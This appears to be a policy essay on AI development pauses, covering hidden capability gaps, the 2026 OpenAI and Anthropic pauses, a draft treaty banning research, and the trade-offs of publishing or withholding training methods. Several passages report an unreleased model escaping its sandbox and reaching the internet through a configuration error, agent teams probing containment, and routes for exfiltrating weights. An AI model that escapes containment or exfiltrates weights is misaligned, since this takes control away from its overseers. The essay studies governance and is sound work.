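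Outsiders could easily think the gap was closing while the company's unreleased methods were pulling further ahead. If the company stopped releasing models, open-weight models would approach the best one on sale, and the measured capability lag would fall, perhaps to zero. But suppose private methods improve threefold a year and public methods twofold. After two years, the private methods would be equivalent to a ninefold increase in computation and the public ones to a fourfold increase, so the company's advantage would have grown by a factor of 2.25. Outsiders would not see that advantage until the cap was lifted and the company used everything it had learned in one large training run.

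Finke points out that developers have a reason to stockpile methods if an agreement has a fixed end date and they are confident that governments won't renew it. They can spend the remaining time preparing for a bigger effort afterwards. Publishing those preparations would help competitors just as the race resumed.

The leading labs also have better AI for research, because they can use their unreleased models while outsiders can use only released ones. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving nearly twice as fast with the help of AI. Anthropic waits 14 days before using new models this way, which slightly limits the advantage, though Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days.

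### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped frontier training twice in 2026. On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. OpenAI stopped frontier training again on 20 September, so training must have restarted by then.

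The second pause followed the incident in which a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed both reinforcement learning and internal inference (running the models inside the company) on 1 October. The September halt therefore went further than a training cap, which would let employees keep using existing models. During the halt, OpenAI still had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and it fixed the previously unknown flaws they found before resuming training.

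OpenAI announced the restart only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For three weeks, anyone relying on the company's public statements would have thought training was still paused. OpenAI also disclosed a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. The disclosure was useful to people who defend computer systems but did not help outsiders train a better model.

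Anthropic's pause is narrower but longer, covering the pre-training of one model from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that more than 100 technical employees have moved off reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference, many of them to alignment (making models behave as intended). Customers can still use existing models. According to UNN, Anthropic has also postponed the full internal deployment of a frontier model and suspended the general release of new ones. The delay was still in force on 3 December, and Amodei has said he will extend it if he isn't satisfied with progress on safety and security by January.

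That combination partly resembles the hidden-gap case, because the models on sale don't improve while smaller-scale research continues inside the company. The transfer of staff has the opposite effect, since those people are no longer improving training methods. Outsiders can't easily tell how much the delay sets Anthropic back. When StanislavKrym (2026) posted Amodei's announcement for discussion in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a commenter called Archimedes asked whether the company might have just finished pre-training other models, in which case it would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway. Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, replied in effect that moving so many researchers is a real sacrifice whatever the timing.

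None of these pauses lasted long enough to reveal much about the floor. In Gan's scenario, a complete halt would close about 5% of a six-month gap if it lasted 11 days, and about 18% if it lasted six weeks. Different measurements of the lag differ by two or three months, so changes that small would be hard to detect. The real pauses were also only partial, and OpenAI released the stronger GPT-6.2 Astra less than seven weeks after it resumed training.

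### Whether a leader can afford to slow down

Amodei argued for slowing down in a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. UNN summarises the concern as being that AI systems that can improve themselves might become hard to monitor, control and keep in line with human goals. The usual objection is that someone less careful will overtake whoever slows down first. Gan treats this as the main obstacle for governments, which fear losing technological leadership to a foreign programme.

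Much depends on which rival the leader is worried about. In the November essay announcing the delay, which StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He calls six weeks a very substantial delay in such a race.

Gan's formulas support his argument in the case of American rivals. A follower that has as much computing power as the leader and borrows nothing needs only 4.4 months to make up a six-month lag, and 1.8 months, or just under eight weeks, to make up a two-month lag. If Anthropic had stopped all its research for six weeks, it would have lost most of a two-month lead over a competitor with equal computing power. Six weeks matters much less against the weaker follower in Gan's main scenario, which needs a year to catch up.

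Investors add to the pressure. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic took 14. UNN attributes the difference to the need to balance safety against demands for new models. Anthropic had gone public on the Nasdaq earlier in November, and its shares later fell below their starting price.

RogerDearnaley defends the middle course. Suppose Anthropic thinks things have an 80% chance of going well if it gets to very powerful AI first, and 60% if another company does. Stopping alone would then make a bad outcome more likely, while slowing down with the others would not. The argument works only if Anthropic is right that it is the safer developer, and every company in the race has reason to believe that about itself. He also suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI now worry less about Chinese competitors because distillation has become harder. If so, the same defences that let the leader pause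 with less risk of being overtaken also reduce what the public can learn during the pause.

A leader that is overtaken during a pause might regain the lead. In one version of Gan's scenario, the leader halts for 36 months and the follower passes it, but the leader still reaches the top of the capability scale first, less than four months after it restarts. Once the follower is in front, it has nobody to borrow from, and its own research runs at about 13% of the leader's full speed at the same capability. The leader also restarts with three more years' worth of chips. For the same reason, Gan's leader can stay ahead while devoting less than 1% of its computing power to improving capability, compared with 50% at full speed.

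This is little comfort if a temporary lead is enough to do lasting damage, for example through a military advantage. It also depends on the follower's own research being weak. A group of well-funded open-weight developers might do stronger research, and the published floor could then keep rising after it passed the halted leader's old models.

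## If research and publication stop too

As long as people can do research and publish it, a cap on large training runs slows the rise of the floor but doesn't stop it. Some proposals for a pause would therefore restrict research too, but they differ on publication. A draft treaty from 2025 would largely ban it, while a rival plan from 2026 would require it.

### What the draft treaty forbids

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants nobody to build superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task) until they can do so safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition that enforces these limits:

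| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty, with more than 10^23 operations | Banned |
| Training below those limits but above 10^22 operations | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it, and it may use only techniques on an approved list |
| Training with less than 10^22 operations | Needs no approval |
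| Running a cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips | Only in a monitored facility |

The treaty would also restrict four kinds of research: training methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training across scattered sites, better chip manufacturing, and better AI chip designs. An international technical body would decide which research to prohibit and which to allow under monitoring. Governments would have to stop anyone from funding, hosting, teaching or publishing prohibited research. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal. A paper like DAPO, which made it cheaper to train a general reasoning model, would probably be illegal to publish.

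To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The drafters think this is feasible because the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Anyone who discovered a better method by accident would report it through a secure channel.

The research rules don't recall papers that are already public. The drafters accept that nobody can stop people from using open weights they have already downloaded, and want to prevent only large modifications. But R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took roughly 6 × 10^21 operations, which is within their limits, so anyone could apply the same published recipe to an old open-weight model without asking permission. This would take almost nine months on 16 chips like DeepSeek's, the most that could stay outside a monitored facility.

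### Why the drafters think a cap is not enough

The drafters estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations. If this trend continued for a little over four years, the same chips could match in a week what that much computation achieves today. Inspectors would have to look for ever smaller clusters, and eventually for home computers.

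Progress can also come in jumps, which give inspectors little warning. The drafters cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed about sevenfold, equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress. They also worry that somebody will find an entirely different approach to AI that needs so few chips that limiting them would hardly matter.

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, offer a list of possible measures rather than a treaty. For research, these include banning dangerous lines of algorithmic work, tracking where key researchers are and whom they work for, monitoring their computers, and instructing AI models not to help speed up AI research. They also list protecting algorithmic secrets and limiting the open release of models with high-risk capabilities, but they don't propose an explicit ban on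 publication. They write that once powerful weights or critical insights are public, preventing their use becomes very difficult, and that governments might have to monitor consumer computers if advanced open models had already spread.

Whether a halt needs a research ban depends on how tightly it limits chips. Barnett and colleagues think stopping production of new AI chips worldwide might delay dangerous AI by decades without a research ban. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* similarly prefers heavy limits on computing power, with research continuing at a slower pace, and thinks this could often gain 15 to 30 years.

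Another commenter there attributes about 90% of algorithmic progress to work that depends on scale, which would make a research ban less necessary. This estimate could be consistent with Barnett's finding that about half of 36 innovations needed only a few chips, if most innovations need little compute but most of the benefit comes from those that need a lot.

### Plan A: research in public

Plan A, which the AI Futures Project released on 9 July 2026, would delay superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The plan is a recommendation written as a scenario. According to Gan, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 in that scenario, pause at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart in 2040. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's authors, argues for replacing the race with about a decade of slower, transparent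 development.

A supplement, the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, compares four arrangements and gives very rough estimates of how much algorithmic progress would leak under three of them.

| Arrangement | Who sees the methods | Share that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Everyone, almost immediately | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors inside a security boundary, with edited reports for outsiders | 47% |
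| Algorithmic security | People inside the data centre, who may not leave or communicate | 14% |
| Shutdown | There is no large-scale research to see | Not applicable |

The supplement recommends total transparency, under which companies would publish their code, algorithms and experiments but keep their weights, much of their training data and some settings secret. Members of the public could buy time in the research data centres, run experiments on partly trained models and watch training as it happened. But the supplement estimates that only about two-thirds of algorithmic progress would become public, partly because improvements to large datasets spread less easily than new architectures. Published research could therefore still lag the frontier even with this much disclosure.

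To protect the weights, the plan limits all data leaving a research data centre to about one megabyte per second and publishes a copy of everything that leaves. The limit alone is a weak defence, because a thief with the whole connection could get a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 out in about eight days. But the thief would also have to disguise the weights as something harmless in a public record that thousands of people might inspect.

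*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* explains that even with transparent research, American and Chinese regulators would ban the most dangerous research directions, but the public could see the evidence behind each ban. Plan A also holds back new algorithms and relies mainly on larger training runs for progress. Its main protection against leaks is having fewer new secrets.

### The argument for a fixed floor

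If a research halt like the draft treaty's begins on date T, nothing new is published after T. Some of the best methods will never have been published, and the people who know them may keep them secret, forget them or die. A team that later restarts from the published record, with the computing power the leading company had on date T, should therefore build a weaker model than that company could have built then.

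The halt fixes t in F(t, C) but not C. What anyone could build with a given amount of computing power stays the same, but the floor can still rise if people get more chips. The draft treaty allows monitored chip production to continue, although it restricts research on better chips and lets the coalition limit yearly output.

The published record would probably keep growing a little after T. Thousands of researchers would leave the AI companies knowing unpublished methods, and the transparency supplement identifies people leaving a secure site as the main way algorithms are expected to escape. Most of what they pass on might reach a rival or a government without becoming public, but a single anonymous post could make a method public permanently. Old secrets can raise the floor only as far as the frontier on date T. Raising it further would require new research, which the treaty forbids.

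Under the treaty, a company planning a run of more than 10^22 operations would also have to show inspectors all its training code and data, and it could use only methods on the approved list. To keep using an unpublished method in such a run, it would have to reveal the method to the technical body. If the body published its list, the public would at least learn that the method works.

Some methods are very likely unpublished, but they may not be worth much. If Buck and Anders are right that few valuable secrets remain, the fixed gap might be only two or three months of progress. It could be considerably larger for long tasks with tools.

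The claim that private knowledge will be lost is the weakest part of the argument. The draft's rules on training and research don't order companies to delete anything, so a company could keep its code, logs and weights for decades. But it would be illegal to teach or publish the prohibited parts, so the archive would mostly help its owner. Code written for today's chips may be hard to run on the hardware available in twenty years. How much gets lost depends on whether someone pays to maintain the files and train people to use them.

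### What surviving weights preserve

Open weights preserve a model's capabilities. If someone keeps a copy of GLM-5.3 and chips that can run it, the model will be as good at programming in 2046 as it is now.

But the weights don't reveal the training recipe, and distilling the model mostly produces a copy. To build a better model, a team has to know which changes to the recipe would help, and the weights are the result of only one recipe. After a long halt, the public could therefore have an excellent programming assistant while nobody outside a few companies knows how to train its successor.

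An open-weight model that could run research experiments for its users, as OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can, would be a partial exception, because its weights would preserve some research skill that could help users work out the missing methods. People could soon remove any instructions not to help with such research by fine-tuning the weights. Barnett and colleagues list models that resist such fine-tuning as an idea that doesn't yet have a working prototype.

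The date of the pause therefore matters. In 2025 the treaty's drafters focused on stopping training because they thought existing models weren't obviously able to advance AI research much. They warned that a later halt would also have to control how people use trained models, which requires more invasive monitoring.

### How long rediscovery would take

Nobody has measured how long it takes to recover frontier methods after a research ban, so any estimate depends on its assumptions. Let V be the value of the missing methods, expressed as a multiple of computation, and r the factor by which a team's methods improve each year. The search then takes

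ln(V) / ln(r) years

In the fast case, the team knows the result is possible, has as many chips as the frontier companies had, and can hire experienced people. Its r is 20, near the middle of an estimate of 16 to 26 for followers catching up to a level others have already reached. This may be too optimistic, because real followers could also learn from released models and the leaders' staff.

In the slow case, the experts have dispersed, experiments have been illegal for years, and the search starts only when the ban ends. The team first spends a year training people, and the assumed r is 1.7, which is half the historical threefold rate on a logarithmic scale. Both cases include three months for a full training run.

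| Value of missing methods | Fast case | Slow case, after the ban ends |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 6 months | 2.5 years |
| 5× | 9 months | 4 years |
| 10× | 12 months | 5.5 years |

The fast case roughly fits the few months that outsiders needed to reproduce AlphaFold 2 and o1. The slow case has no good precedent. If the ban lasted twenty years, the public would get back to the old frontier 22 to 26 years after the pause began. In the fast case, getting chips might cause as much delay as working out the methods, because a team without chips would have to build a data centre. Finke cites build times of about four months for the fastest frontier data centre so far and 12 months for the fastest planned one at gigawatt scale.

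The amount of computation needed is even less certain. Suppose seven methods are missing. If finding each one took 2 × 10^21 operations, which was enough for about half the innovations on Barnett's list, 16 H100s could do all the experiments in ten days. If each took as many operations as the most computation-heavy innovation on the list, the same 16 chips would need five and a half years, while a cluster of 100,000 H100s would need about eight hours. These figures leave out most failed experiments.

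Computing power is therefore unlikely to be the bottleneck for a team with a frontier cluster, but a lack of it could stop a small group working in secret. If a ban disperses researchers but doesn't control large clusters, a well-equipped state could still achieve something close to the fast case by keeping its experts together and ignoring the rules on experiments.

### The case for publishing what companies know

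If the leading companies agree to halt, they will have to decide what to do with their unpublished methods. Publishing them would immediately let others do most of what the companies could do with the same chips. A team restarting in twenty years would have little to rediscover, and no single company's failure could destroy the knowledge.

Publication would also let outsiders judge the existing models. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, by an evaluator at METR, describes how hard this is now. To assess the risk of companies losing control of their models, METR had to show in advance why each question was relevant, so it couldn't just ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Company lawyers reviewed the answers, and for months only a tiny group at METR could discuss all the information. When more people saw it, they raised considerations the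 group had missed.

If all the methods were public, researchers at universities and rival companies could look for dangers nobody had thought to ask about. The transparency supplement adds that regulators currently depend on company employees for technical advice, even though those employees have a stake in the answer. Outside safety researchers could test their ideas on the latest methods. Companies would also find it harder to train a hidden loyalty into a model that governments rely on.

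The supplement also argues that companies would have less reason to race for better algorithms if competitors could see them immediately. This matters most while development continues, as it does for most of Plan A. A complete halt would leave no new algorithms to race for and no new models to assess, so the case for publishing would rest more on later recovery and on scrutiny of the models already in use.

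### The case for withholding it

A company can't take back a method once it has published it, which is a strong reason to wait when nobody knows which method might let a small group build something dangerous. Publication would give the leading companies' methods to everyone secretly violating the pause from its first day, without their having to steal files or recruit insiders.

The danger grows if chips keep accumulating. *Additional research for Plan A* reports Tom Davidson's objection that Plan A would build up "dry tinder", meaning computing power that regulators keep out of AI research but that companies or governments could quickly redirect to it if the agreement collapsed. If the methods were public, everyone who owned chips could start that research immediately.

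A commenter on *AI 2040* wants to limit advanced AI knowledge to researchers with security clearance and keep American and Chinese officials constantly present in each other's laboratories. The commenter points out that OpenAI and Anthropic built their success on the transformer, which Google gave away. The commenter argues that most technical progress spreads through this kind of sharing, and that stopping it would slow the whole field.

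But the two governments would still see everything. Someone replying to this proposal notes that if researchers found a very efficient route to superintelligence, both governments would know about it and either could secretly use it. Withholding methods from the public protects against small groups and less advanced states, but much less against the two countries best able to cheat. It also leaves those two governments and a few companies in control of any restart. One of Plan A's authors objects that limiting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though he would consider such limits given enough political support.

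Such secrecy has precedents, although their legal basis is not fully settled. A 1946 US law treats information about making nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person works for a private company. In 1979, the government sued to stop *The Progressive* from printing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb. The case might have led the Supreme Court to rule on whether the law violates free speech, but the government dropped it.

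Publishing would also face opposition. Planned Obsolescence concedes that publishing would wipe out extremely valuable intellectual property and much of the United States' lead over China. The transparency supplement warns that if companies couldn't keep results private, they might avoid safety research that could embarrass them.

### How publication changes a violator's chances

Publication gives a violator a better start, but it also makes cheating easier to detect, because outsiders who know what normal training looks like can compare it with a company's records. Gan's model is a rough way to weigh the two effects. In his main example, a pause is worth keeping as long as a secret violator would need at least 6.9 months to catch up. If the violator starts six months behind, that condition holds for 18.9 months. After that, growing stocks of chips would let the violator catch up in less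 than 6.9 months.

If publication cuts the violator's lag to three months, the agreement holds for less than nine months by Gan's equation. If publication also halves the cost of monitoring, the agreement holds for about 21 months, slightly longer than without publication. Both reductions are assumptions, and a smaller saving on monitoring could make publication harmful. The example also assumes that monitors look in the right places, and published methods don't help them find an undeclared cluster.

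Governments could instead seal the unpublished methods in an archive and release them when the restrictions end. This would shorten the slow case without helping a violator during the pause, as long as nobody broke into the archive. But outside scientists would learn nothing from it in the meantime. The archive would also need custodians who understood the files well enough to keep them usable, and they would be among the few people who still knew how to build a frontier model.
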